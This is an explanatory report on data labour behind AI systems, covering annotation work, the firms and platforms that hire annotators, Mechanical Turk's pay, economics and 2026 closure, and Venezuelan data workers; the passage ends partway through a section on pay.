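# Data labour in AI supply chains: why annotators are treated as interchangeable, and the worker-centred alternatives

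## What data workers do and who hires them

Data labour is paid human work on the data that AI developers use to train and test their systems. Most current AI systems learn tasks such as recognising a pedestrian or answering a medical question politely by finding patterns in large collections of examples that people have already sorted, described or judged. These people are data workers, and those who attach labels or judgements to items such as images, sentences or model answers are called annotators. AI developers employ few data workers directly. Most get their work through an intermediary, which may be a platform, an outsourcing firm or a staffing company, and the buyers of their work commonly hire, pay and replace them as if they were interchangeable.

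The arrangement goes back about twenty years. In 2005, Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks. The developers of ImageNet, the picture collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, recruited workers there. More than 50,000 people labelled the collection's 14 million images by hand, according to Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues in *Where does AI come from?* (2025).

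### The tasks

The simplest task is classification. An annotator marks a customer review as positive or negative, or picks a category for a photograph from a taxonomy, the fixed list of categories and definitions that comes with the job. For maps, robots and self-driving cars, annotators draw boxes around vehicles, polygons over buildings, or outlines in three-dimensional laser scans. For voice assistants, some workers record sentences while others transcribe speech and note the speaker's mood or the background noise.

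For chatbots, annotators compare two answers from a model and choose the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists this among its data workers' tasks, along with scoring answers against set criteria and trying to provoke unsafe ones. According to the statement, outside "data work platforms" are responsible for engaging and managing the workers.

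A model can practise programming by trial and error because a machine can test whether code runs. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so developers pay professionals to write one. On one project described in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask and an ideal answer to each, then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Other data work is much less formal. In *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, Dachwitz (2026) mentions a Chilean data worker who films her household chores so that developers can train robots on the footage.

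Some of this work happens after a system's release. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues distinguish "preparation" of training data from "verification", in which people check a working system's output, and "impersonation", in which people do what customers believe the software does. In their clearest example of impersonation, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, watched the pictures from "smart" cameras in French shops and spotted the shoplifters themselves.

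Content moderation is related to annotation, but moderators decide whether posts stay on a social network, while annotators' decisions become examples for a model. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) excludes moderators whose decisions never feed an AI system. The two jobs have become harder to separate because moderators now also train the filtering software and correct it when it fails (Tubaro, 2025, *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*). The same firms sell both services. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 companies in the two trades in Africa, and some of their staff are contracted as "customer service representatives" while they annotate, moderate and answer customers at once.

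### One item, there and back

*Safe RLHF* (2023) shows how pairs of chatbot answers are usually labelled. The researchers wanted a model that was helpful without being harmful, so they hired a local annotation firm to judge which of two answers was better on each quality. They learned from early conversations with the firm that workers found it hard to judge the two qualities separately, so they wrote two guides. The firm assembled annotators with experience of text projects, trained them and gave them the answers in batches. Each finished batch went automatically to the firm's quality-control team and then to the researchers, who checked it again.

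Other firms, described in *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), add more layers of review. A quality analyst checks the work, a senior analyst rechecks a random sample, and a project manager makes a last check before delivery, by which point accuracy is usually around 98 per cent. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) reports that people at two annotation companies essentially defined quality as doing what the client expects. The 98 per cent figure therefore measures agreement with the client's reading of the data, which may or may not be the best one.

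If checkers in an outsourcing firm find a case that the instructions do not cover, they can refer it to the client, who may then change the instructions. Open platforms have no comparable channel, and Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues met platform workers who had given up reporting even technical faults.

The chain can be much longer than three links. One worker in France checked whether an American company's voice assistant had understood its users. The company used a Chinese platform, which had posted the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor. A contractor in Italy managed the work from day to day.

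### Three ways of hiring

On an open platform, the requester (the company or researcher who posts the tasks) writes the instructions, offers a price per task and judges the result. According to the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, workers register, sometimes pass a qualification test and look for tasks that suit them, and the platform pays them and keeps a fee once the requester approves the finished work. Requesters can refuse to pay for work they find poor, and their instructions may say so. One set quoted in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) warns that people who give low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". Other workers' speed often matters more than any set time limit, since a project can run out of tasks before slower workers submit.

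Platforms decide when workers are paid. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten workers in China and Australia, reports that American platforms generally pay when work is submitted, while Chinese platforms often pay only after it passes a check. Workers can reach Microsoft's internal platform, UHRS, only through outside vendors, which adds another step to payment. One Egyptian worker interviewed for *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) said that a vendor held each payment for 39 days before passing it on.

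Data workers at outsourcing firms work in offices under managers, usually with employment contracts. The client buys either a volume of work, say 50,000 tasks a day, or a number of people. In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed the second kind of contract for 160 hours at two Indian centres. Nearly 100 annotators there supported cashierless shops, mostly in richer countries, by working out what a customer had taken when the software could not. Every week the client dictated how many people it wanted on each shift, with the most at night, when North Americans were shopping. Managers then scheduled workers' days off around those numbers.

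The client and the annotation firm agree on a price, and the firm sets the annotators' wage, which the client may not know. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a collection of labelled company statements about modern slavery, researchers wrote the specification and estimated that they paid the annotation firm at least US$18 an hour. They believed the annotators received a fair wage, but they had to ask the firm for a better estimate.

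The newest model is the marketplace for credentialed experts. Mercor, a prominent example, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. The marketplace recruits people by their degrees and careers, advertises an hourly rate and supervises the work. The client decides what it wants and for how long, and the experts often don't learn its name. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among those who take these jobs. Yang found that specialists in rich countries earned A$400–800 an hour when they could get the rare tasks that paid so well, while most of the interviewees did general labelling for as little as A$6 a day.

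### Buyers, suppliers and regions

Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (March 2026) maps the largest buyers' suppliers for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. A commercial database listed almost 500 firms in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft used 15 each. Twenty of the 30 had their headquarters in the United States, although much of the work happens elsewhere. The true number of intermediaries is probably higher, because the buyers disclose little and Silva had to rely on public documents and press reports. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name their annotation suppliers.

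Those counts help to explain why clients have more bargaining power than intermediaries. A single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue, while the client uses several intermediaries and can move work among them. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, one of the best-known suppliers. Google, reportedly the source of about a fifth of Scale's income, quickly said it would end the relationship, and a month later Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that no evidence links Meta's investment to its contributors' earnings or opportunities. Amazon pointed to supply-chain standards that require safe conditions and respectful treatment of workers.

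Data workers' conditions and employers depend heavily on where they live. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues compared three regions between 2018 and 2022, collecting 908 questionnaires in France, 294 in Madagascar and 2,428 from Spain and Latin America, as well as several hundred interviews. French workers mostly did tasks alone at home, and about two thirds had another job. In Madagascar, where a home internet connection is expensive, small firms employed graduates in offices to serve mainly French clients. Those workers had colleagues, contracts and steadier pay, though the contracts were often short and the pay often late. Venezuelans worked from home for international platforms and did the lowest-paid tasks on offer.

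The study traces part of this pattern to the work itself. A client who wants thousands of voice recordings can buy them from strangers, but one who wants confidential camera footage checked needs workers it can trust, so it pays for a more stable arrangement. The study also concludes that employment status alone does not explain poor conditions, since the Malagasy employees had as little access to the AI developers' money as the freelancers did. The samples differ too much between countries for a strict comparison, and the fieldwork ended before chatbots created most of today's demand for ranking and expert writing. Even so, the finding about contracts suggests that making freelancers employees of an intermediary with little money may change less than reformers hope.

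Workers share some complaints under every hiring model. Pay is low. Egyptian platform workers in the survey by Raymond and colleagues averaged US$1.22 an hour, slightly above the country's average hourly wage, but found so little work that their monthly platform income was less than half the minimum wage. Much of workers' time is unpaid, including time spent searching for tasks, according to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*. In the United States, workers also complain of unpaid waiting and training, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* by the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Work can disappear without notice, and *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, describes contracts of under six months. Some of the material is distressing even outside content moderation. Casilli's *New Report by AFP* reproduces a Kenyan labeller's account of zooming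 in on dead people's wounds to outline them. Most microworkers in the World Bank's survey nonetheless wanted to continue, though the survey ran as a paid task on the platform and so missed anyone who had already left.

### How many people do this work

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. The most widely cited figure is the World Bank's 2023 estimate that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work of any kind. The lower number is based on website data and registered accounts. The higher one is extrapolated to the rest of the world from a survey in 17 countries, and includes people who do such work only as a marginal sideline. Both numbers include freelance designers and programmers as well as people doing small tasks, as Casilli (2023) stressed in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* when the report came out. Brookings' *Reimagining the future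 of data and AI labor in the Global South* nevertheless presents the range as 150 to 430 million "data laborers".

The World Bank also estimates that there are 156.4 million "microworkers", people who do small online tasks. It found that 35.9 per cent of survey respondents did some microwork and applied that share to its upper estimate of 435 million gig workers. The result is close to the lower estimate for all gig work only by coincidence. Microwork also includes filling in surveys, liking social media posts and solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while the figure leaves out office staff at outsourcing firms. Counts of registered accounts can greatly overstate the number of people working. *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) found 163 million freelancer profiles, of which only about 19 million had ever obtained work.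 There are probably millions of data workers, but a more exact figure depends on which tasks count and on whether to include someone who did an hour's labelling last year.

### Three meanings of "interchangeable"

GIZ writes that firms often treat this labour as "an interchangeable computational resource". The phrase covers three separate things.

Labels are interchangeable if any competent person's label for an item can replace any other's. The annotation companies in *Quality Assured* (2024), a study of image labelling, treated labels this way when they assigned images to annotators at random. Label aggregation combines several people's labels for an item into one, for example by majority vote. It often relies on the same assumption, and outvoted labels are treated as mistakes.

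Workers are interchangeable if a buyer can replace one with another at little cost. The client of the Indian checkout team ordered a certain number of people per shift, and the centre chose who came.

Annotators are interchangeable if the task doesn't use what each of them knows about the subject. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) observes that small groups of researchers and practitioners write most categories and instructions, which annotators then apply. In Egypt, 60 per cent of the surveyed workers had a science or technical degree, and some believed that hiding their qualifications would improve their chances of getting work. One asked, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?"

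Any of the three can be true without the others. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers hired 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, and had to discard the answers of 23. The workers were easy to find and replace, but their labels were far from equivalent. Discarding those answers raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93, compared with about $69 for local students. On expert marketplaces, a project may depend entirely on what a copywriter or a lawyer knows, but the client can still cancel it within days. Routine labelling such as drawing boxes around cars requires no specialist knowledge, yet Yang found that companies wanted to keep experienced annotators because newcomers need training and take time to become fast.

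## Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk for its own use. The system distributed jobs that were easy for people but hard for software, such as labelling data for Amazon's online shop, among many workers at once. IEEE Spectrum recounts that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, decided to sell the system to other businesses and called it "artificial artificial intelligence". The service is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon later advertised it as "human intelligence through an API" (an API is an interface that lets one program use another).

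Over 21 years, Amazon Mechanical Turk became the best-known example of treating data workers as replaceable. A few ordinary features of its software were enough to cause this.

### From task to approval score

A requester started by splitting a job into separate tasks. In Amazon's example, a project to categorise 10,000 images becomes 10,000 tasks that hundreds of people can work on at the same time. The requester set the price and the time limit, and could have several people answer each item and take the majority answer. Requesters saw each worker as an ID code, and because a program could post the tasks and collect the results, nobody at the requesting company had to speak to a worker.

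Requesters also decided who could see a task. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a page of instructions for programmers, explains how to hide a task, even in search results, from workers who fail a given condition. One very common condition was the approval percentage, the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters had approved. Amazon gives a threshold of 95 per cent as an example. Workers who had submitted fewer than 100 tasks were treated as having 100 per cent approval, so requesters who wanted to exclude beginners could also set a minimum number of approved tasks.

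Once a worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve it or reject it without paying. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for a rejection, but Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes. Under the agreement, the requester owned the work as soon as it was done, with no exception for rejected work, so a requester could refuse to pay and keep the answer. A worker who objected could write to the requester, but doing so revealed the worker's name and email address. Amazon warned in its *FAQs* that some requesters did not check their messages every day.

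A rejection also affected the worker's future income. Suppose a worker has submitted 500 tasks and requesters have approved 490 of them, an approval rate of 98 per cent. One requester then rejects a batch of 20, perhaps because of a mistake in its own answer key. The worker's rate falls to 490 out of 520, or 94.2 per cent, and the worker loses access to every task that requires at least 95 per cent. The worker then needs 80 approvals in a row, on the tasks still available, to get back to 95 per cent. The requester can post the same batch again and have other people start on it within minutes.

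### People as computation

Lilly Irani, a scholar of technology and work, set out the best-known criticism of this design in *The Cultural Work of Microwork* (2013). Programmers could call on people in a line of code, as they would call a function that sorts a list, so they could think of themselves as building software even though they were also managing a workforce. The arrangement suited start-ups because investors pay more for a technology company than for a company with thousands of low-paid clerks. Irani quotes a requester who explained that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid.

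This interpretation of how programmers saw their work doesn't establish how many requesters saw it that way. Some academic researchers answered messages and took care over pay. But Irani's argument applies even to considerate requesters, because someone with 10,000 one-cent answers to check can't look into each complaint. They have to rely on an automatic rule, which will sometimes reject good work.

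For *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri did fieldwork in the United States and India on four platforms, including Mechanical Turk. They found that many workers were in regular contact with each other. Workers shared links to good tasks, warned friends about bad requesters, helped newcomers open accounts and sometimes did tasks together. In an ordinary company, paid supervisors and colleagues would do much of this. Gray and Suri conclude that platforms had shifted many of the costs of finding, training and supporting staff to the workers, who did this work unpaid and out of the requesters' sight.

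For *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues asked more than 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers which other workers they communicated with. They found a substantial network, but a large share of the workers appeared to have no contact with others.

Experienced workers also knew things newcomers did not, chiefly which tasks would pay off and which requesters would reject work unfairly. *The Expertise Involved in Deciding which HITs are Worth Doing* (Hanrahan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats this knowledge as a form of expertise ("HIT", for Human Intelligence Task, was Amazon's word for a task). This expertise raised workers' own income but gave requesters little reason to keep them. Requesters could write their own tests of knowledge, or restrict a task to "Masters", whom Amazon selected with statistical models. Masters status reflected a good record across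 many kinds of task, and workers could not apply for it.

### The case for an open platform

Mechanical Turk required no degree, interview or references. Applicants supplied a name, an address and tax details, and Amazon replied within three business days. For some people, this easy entry was the main attraction. *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser who started in 2008 while on maternity leave. She went full time in 2012 after losing her job, because she could do the work while caring for a son with special needs. She called it meaningful income with flexible hours.

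Small buyers benefited too. There was no minimum project size, so a graduate student with $200 could collect data that had once required a research assistant or a survey company. Letting requesters reject work is also defensible, because a platform that admits anyone will admit some people who click at random, and requesters need protection from them. The discarded answers in the pronoun study show that this problem is real.

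Krystal Kauffman, another organiser, accepts part of this case. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she describes turning to the platform in 2015 after a serious illness, when few employers offered remote work. But she argues that workers in her position did not choose low pay, because they had no meaningful alternative. Access was also less open than it looked, since many workers outside the United States could be paid only in Amazon gift cards.

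The benefits of open access don't justify every feature of Mechanical Turk's design. Amazon could have admitted the same people, let them choose the same hours and still let workers appeal when a requester rejected a whole batch. Reviewing the rejection of a single five-cent task would cost more than the task pays, but a single review of a decision affecting several hundred workers would cost no more than the combined pay at stake.

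### What workers earned

Before 2017, most estimates of pay relied on what workers said they earned. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) instead used logs from a browser plugin that 2,676 workers installed. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plugin recorded when they accepted each task and when they submitted or returned it. The logs covered 3.8 million tasks from about 20,000 requesters.

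A simple calculation, dividing each worker's rewards by the total time between accepting and finishing tasks, gave a median of $1.77 an hour. This method counts some time twice, because workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them. Correcting for the overlap raised the median to $2.11, and also counting short gaps between tasks lowered it to $1.99. By the first method, only 111 workers, or about 4 per cent, earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

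Unpaid time can quickly reduce a worker's hourly rate. If a task pays 50 cents and takes five minutes, a worker who always has the next one ready completes 12 an hour and earns $6. If finding each task and reading its instructions takes another five minutes, the worker completes six an hour and earns $3. If the requester then rejects one of the six, the worker earns $2.50.

The loss from searching is much smaller in the logs than in this example. Gaps between tasks made up about 4,600 of 103,000 hours. But Hara and colleagues counted only gaps of up to a minute, so a worker who spent ten minutes looking for a worthwhile task appeared to have stopped work. The true loss was larger, though it can't be calculated from these data.

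Tasks that workers started and then returned took far more time, about 45,800 of 144,000 hours. A worker might return a task because the instructions made no sense or the page was broken. This total is also doubtful, because half of the returned tasks lasted under 29 seconds while the average was over six minutes, which suggests that some people left a task open and walked away. Even if all returned tasks are left out, the sample's combined earnings come to only about $2.60 per hour of submitted work.

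Requesters rejected only 0.6 per cent of the tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded. Workers knew that a rejection could lower their approval rate, and Hara and colleagues suggest that they may have returned doubtful tasks to avoid one. If so, the power to reject mattered mostly as a threat, and workers lost the work they had put into the tasks they returned.

The average requester paid $11.58 an hour and the median requester $4.57, but low-paying requesters posted much more of the work. Transcribing data, one of the largest categories, paid a median of $1.24 an hour, while evaluating videos paid $10.30. Tasks that required workers to have a minimum approval percentage paid a median of $2.30 an hour, slightly less than the $2.45 for tasks with no requirement at all. In its guide *Fair payment*, the workers' organisation Turkopticon asks requesters to pay more when they set stricter conditions.

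The workers in this study chose to install a plugin that displayed hourly pay, so they probably watched their earnings more closely than most. That could have made them better at finding good tasks, or they may have installed it because they were earning too little. The figures also mostly describe late 2015 and 2016.

### Why a requester could pay so little

In a competitive market, a buyer who pays far below the going rate soon finds that nobody will do the work. Mechanical Turk should have been very competitive, because it had thousands of requesters and workers could switch between them in seconds. Economists test this by measuring e, the percentage rise in the number of workers who take a buyer's tasks when that buyer raises pay by 1 per cent. If 2 per cent more workers take the task, e is 2.

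A low e gives the buyer monopsony power, the power to pay workers less than their work is worth to the buyer because few leave when pay falls. Suppose each finished task is worth v to a requester, who pays w for it, and the number of workers who accept is proportional to w raised to the power e. The requester's profit is then proportional to (v − w) × wᵉ. Paying slightly more brings in extra workers, on each of whom the requester makes v − w, but it also adds to the cost of everyone who would have come anyway. Profit is highest where the two effects balance, at e × (v − w) / w = 1. Rearranging gives

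wage = value of the work × e / (1 + e).

Workers receive 91 per cent of what their work is worth to the requester if e is 10, and half if e is 1.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated e, the elasticity of labour supply, at around 0.1 for Mechanical Turk, which would leave workers with 9 per cent of the value they produce. In one of their two methods, they recorded how long some 645,000 batches of tasks stayed on the site and used machine learning to adjust for differences between the tasks. They found that 10 per cent more pay shortened the time a batch took to fill by less than 1 per cent.

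Second, they reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random. In one, 1,800 workers were offered a task judging whether a product review was positive or negative. At 3 cents, 357 out of 600 accepted, compared with 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Raising pay by two thirds brought in 14 more people. This experiment alone can't rule out that pay had no effect, but the five experiments and the site data all pointed to a small effect.

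The working paper (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) concludes that workers received "less than 20% of their productivity". This is higher than 9 per cent because the model combines workers' decisions to start a job and to continue it, and each responds somewhat to pay. The abstract of the published article does not give this percentage, but it reports "substantial monopsony power" and suggests that other markets with many buyers and sellers might have it too.

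The percentage depends on several assumptions, most importantly that requesters use all the power they have. The formula gives the wage that a profit-maximising requester would choose, and neither Dube and colleagues nor Hara and colleagues measured what the work was worth. If a task that paid $2 an hour was worth $4 an hour to the requester, the worker received half of its value, whatever e was. More than a quarter of the requesters in the plugin data paid above the federal minimum wage, which suggests that many were following a norm or a funder's rule rather than paying as little as they could.

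Another assumption is that the response to one posting captures the whole effect of higher pay. A requester who pays well for months may build a following, which would make e higher in the long run than a single posting shows. Workers in three of the experiments had also said beforehand that they wanted to hear about more work, so they may have been unusually willing to accept. The data from the site don't have that problem and gave a similar result.

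Other simplifications make the formula overstate the workers' share of the value of their work. It assumes that requesters are impatient, but Dube and colleagues show in an appendix that a requester who can wait loses less by offering low pay, because a worker may accept it later. This widens the gap between pay and value. The formula also leaves out Amazon's fee. According to Amazon's *Pricing*, the company charged requesters 20 per cent on top of the reward, or 40 per cent for tasks with ten or more workers, with a minimum of one cent each time. With a 20 per cent fee and e at 0.1, the worker's share falls from 9 to under 8 per cent.

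The estimate of e is therefore much firmer than the estimate of the workers' share. Dube and colleagues explain the value of e by the difficulty workers had in comparing jobs. Tasks differed in length, interest and risk of rejection, and the site did not let anyone sort them by real hourly pay. This helps to explain why workers were slow to leave even though they were easy to replace. A requester lost little when one person left, because others were available, but low pay drove few people away, because they couldn't tell where to find better pay.

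### Ratings and campaigns

In 2008 Irani and fellow researcher Six Silberman asked Mechanical Turk workers what a bill of rights for them should contain. Many answers concerned unfair rejections and slow or low pay. Amazon gave requesters scores for workers but at that time gave workers no comparable scores for requesters, so Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that displayed other workers' ratings beside each requester's name, for pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication.

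Turkopticon's ratings were useful to workers. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov posted tasks under requester names with different Turkopticon reputations and found that well-rated names attracted workers faster. They also did tasks for other requesters and found that well-rated ones paid about 40 per cent more per hour, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. In the formula, ratings can raise e by showing workers where else they can go. But ratings can't create more well-paid tasks, and when everyone watches the same good requesters, the best work runs out sooner.

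To keep the ratings going, unpaid volunteers constantly had to maintain the software, moderate reviews and deal with angry requesters, while Amazon could change the underlying website at any time. Turkopticon later became an organisation run by workers. Kauffman, who joined as an organiser in 2020, describes helping people with mass rejections, suspensions by faulty algorithms and bans on relatives who shared an internet connection. Organisers met Amazon's staff and proposed solutions, but could not make Amazon adopt them. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that Amazon locked hundreds of American workers out of their accounts in May 2024, apparently because of a fault in its payment system.

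Niloufar Salehi and other Stanford researchers created Dynamo with Irani and several workers in 2014 to help workers act collectively. Members could propose campaigns anonymously and vote on which to pursue. *We Are Dynamo* (Salehi, Irani and colleagues, 2015) describes two that went ahead. In one, workers sent letters to Bezos about who they were and why they did the work. "I am a human being, not an algorithm," wrote Kristy Milland, who ran a workers' forum. In the other, workers wrote guidelines for academic requesters on fair pay, clear instructions and proper reasons for rejection.

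The guidelines gave researchers a standard that workers had written. Some universities adopted fair-pay rules, and the Russell Sage Foundation, a research funder, set a minimum wage for the crowdwork it funded. But the guidelines were voluntary and addressed academics, not the companies that bought large amounts of cheap transcription. The letters won press coverage but did not lead to an agreement with Amazon.

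Salehi and colleagues found that campaigns on Dynamo tended either to lose momentum or to break down in arguments. Preventing this required people to set deadlines, write drafts and settle disputes, and workers earned nothing for the time they spent doing so. Amazon also reportedly closed the requester account that Dynamo used to check that new members were real Mechanical Turk workers, so Dynamo could no longer grow.

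### Language models and the closure

Amazon's terms forbade workers to use "robots, scripts, or other automated methods" in place of their own judgement. Chatbots made this rule much harder to enforce. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they estimate that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

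The Next Web gives the higher figure as a share of Mechanical Turk workers in general, but the experiment involved fewer than 50 summaries of one kind. Chatbots are especially good at summarising, so the result is weak evidence about image labelling or surveys. The same researchers later cut chatbot use by about half by asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to paste text. Even so, the finding was bad for the platform, because requesters could no longer be confident that they were paying for a person's judgement, and they could get a chatbot's answer more cheaply from the chatbot itself.

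Pawloski said that Amazon had been putting less into Mechanical Turk for years while many workers moved to competitors. On 30 July 2026 Amazon stopped accepting new customers and said in a notice that existing users would "not be impacted by this change." On 25 August it put up a banner announcing that the service would close permanently on 30 September. According to Kauffman, only some users saw the banner, and most of the workers she came across heard the news from each other. Amazon emailed workers two days after the banner went up. The companies that still relied on the platform, including insurers and travel firms, had the same five weeks to find another supplier.

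In the banner, Amazon said that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment", but did not say what it had assessed. Language models, competition and years of neglect are all plausible reasons. Amazon has not confirmed any of them or said how many people were still working there. Its documentation mentions more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that is the number registered, and probably far fewer people lost a regular income.

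Under Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, and Amazon automatically approved anything they had not reviewed by then. Workers had until 30 November to check their payment details, a month longer than Amazon first allowed, and can see their transaction history until 28 January 2027. The page mentions no compensation for workers and no way for them to transfer their approval records to another platform.

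## Venezuelan workers on data platforms

Mechanical Turk fell out of favour with AI developers long before it closed. In 2017 carmakers such as Volkswagen and BMW began spending heavily on self-driving cars and needed their video footage labelled frame by frame. They wanted at least 99 per cent accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), and a general marketplace could not guarantee it. Platforms that specialised in AI data took over the work. A large share of the people who signed up were Venezuelans, whose economy was collapsing at the time.

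### Why Venezuela

Venezuela depended on oil exports, so its economy suffered when oil prices fell in the mid-2010s. Political instability and sanctions added to the damage, and inflation averaged about 3,000 per cent in 2020. In *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, Julián Posada quotes Melba, a retired employee of the state oil company. Her monthly pension of 1.8 million bolívars was worth about one dollar and would not buy half a dozen eggs. Foreign platforms paid in dollars, so even the smallest tasks paid well compared with local wages.

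Venezuela also had many educated people with computers and no good jobs. Before the crisis, the government had expanded education and given free laptops to schoolchildren and teachers. Families kept or sold these laptops, and adults later used them for data work. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 per cent of the 214 Venezuelan data workers surveyed had a university degree, often in engineering or computing, compared with 41 per cent in Argentina and 43 per cent in Brazil. Florian Schmidt, a German researcher who tracked the industry's growth, told MIT Technology Review that "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure" made the boom possible.

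Venezuelans began joining data platforms before most platforms started recruiting them. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) surveyed CrowdFlower workers in ten countries twice. Between the two rounds, the share of Venezuelans who spent more than 40 hours a week on the platform rose from 9.6 to 19.5 per cent. By mid-2018, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two other platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up three quarters of each one's workforce.

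Scale AI followed in 2019 with Remotasks, its platform for workers, which had first recruited in the Philippines and Kenya. When the company noticed more sign-ups from Venezuela, it began advertising there on social media and offering referral codes. It wanted Venezuelans for its most laborious projects, which involved labelling three-dimensional laser scans for self-driving cars.

Venezuelan labour was cheap, but at least one platform still limited its use. In interviews for their three-region comparison, Tubaro and colleagues learned that this platform gave Venezuelans access to only 10 per cent of the tasks in international projects.

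### Posada's argument about households

Posada, a sociologist and information scientist at Yale University, grew up in neighbouring Colombia. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that he chose the subject as a doctoral student after Schmidt presented web-traffic figures with an unexplained peak in Venezuela. He had money for fieldwork in Latin America, but the pandemic forced him to do the research online in 2020 and 2021.

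Posada studied three platforms and gave them invented names. Tasksource mostly supplied labelled images for self-driving cars, Workerhub handled content moderation and online shopping data, and Clickrating supplied people to check a search engine's results. He also signed up and did tasks himself. For *Embedded Reproduction* he interviewed 38 workers between February and August 2021, most of whom he found through eleven online groups.

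The resulting book, *Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), takes its title from "extractivism", a common term in Latin America for an economy built on exporting raw materials, with most of the profit made elsewhere. Posada argues that data platforms also extract value, by seeking out people whom an economic crisis has left with few choices. The platforms pay only for finished tasks, and the workers' households cover most of the other costs of keeping a workforce available.

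María told interviewers that she and her husband Rogelio worked "full time" for Workerhub, on two computers they shared with their children. Three of their four children, one of them under 18, took over when the parents were cooking or their backs hurt. Workers on Tasksource went through a week-long course and then a trial period, both unpaid.

Workers were also not paid for the time they spent waiting for tasks. Tasks on Clickrating could appear before dawn and run out within seconds, so some workers paid three to five dollars a month, roughly 5 per cent of a typical worker's earnings, to join private groups whose software alerted them to new tasks. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan engineer who labelled data for the platform Appen, told MIT Technology Review that she kept a similar alarm on while she slept. She once missed a $100 task because she had gone for a walk.

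None of Posada's interviewees lived alone, and relatives who didn't work for the platform, mostly women, did much of the housework. Wilmar's mother-in-law cooked every meal from Monday to Friday, cleaned the house and bathed his children while he worked. Posada calls this "embedded reproduction", meaning that the unpaid work of keeping someone fed, healthy and able to work depends on the family and community around them.

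Getting paid took further effort. Platforms sent dollars or cryptocurrency to digital wallets, and workers then had to find a local trader who would exchange the money for bolívars without cheating them. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) describes a large network of firms and other intermediaries between the platform and the worker. Roberto, a Black worker, waited a month for one wallet to verify his identity, a delay that Posada connects with the poor accuracy of facial recognition on darker skin. Workers could not withdraw anything until they had earned a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, and they lost their earnings if the platform closed their account before they reached it.

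Some of these burdens are not specific to platform work, since other freelancers also buy their own computers and families also cook for people with salaried jobs. The argument is stronger for training and waiting, because clients get trained workers who start within seconds, and nobody pays the workers for the hours they spend training and waiting. The amount the platforms saved is unknown because Posada's evidence comes from workers, not from the companies' accounts.

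### Whether the work paid better than local jobs

In 2019, Mike Volpi, an investor in Scale AI, gave the usual reply to such criticism when he said that labelling data in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than pulling a rickshaw.

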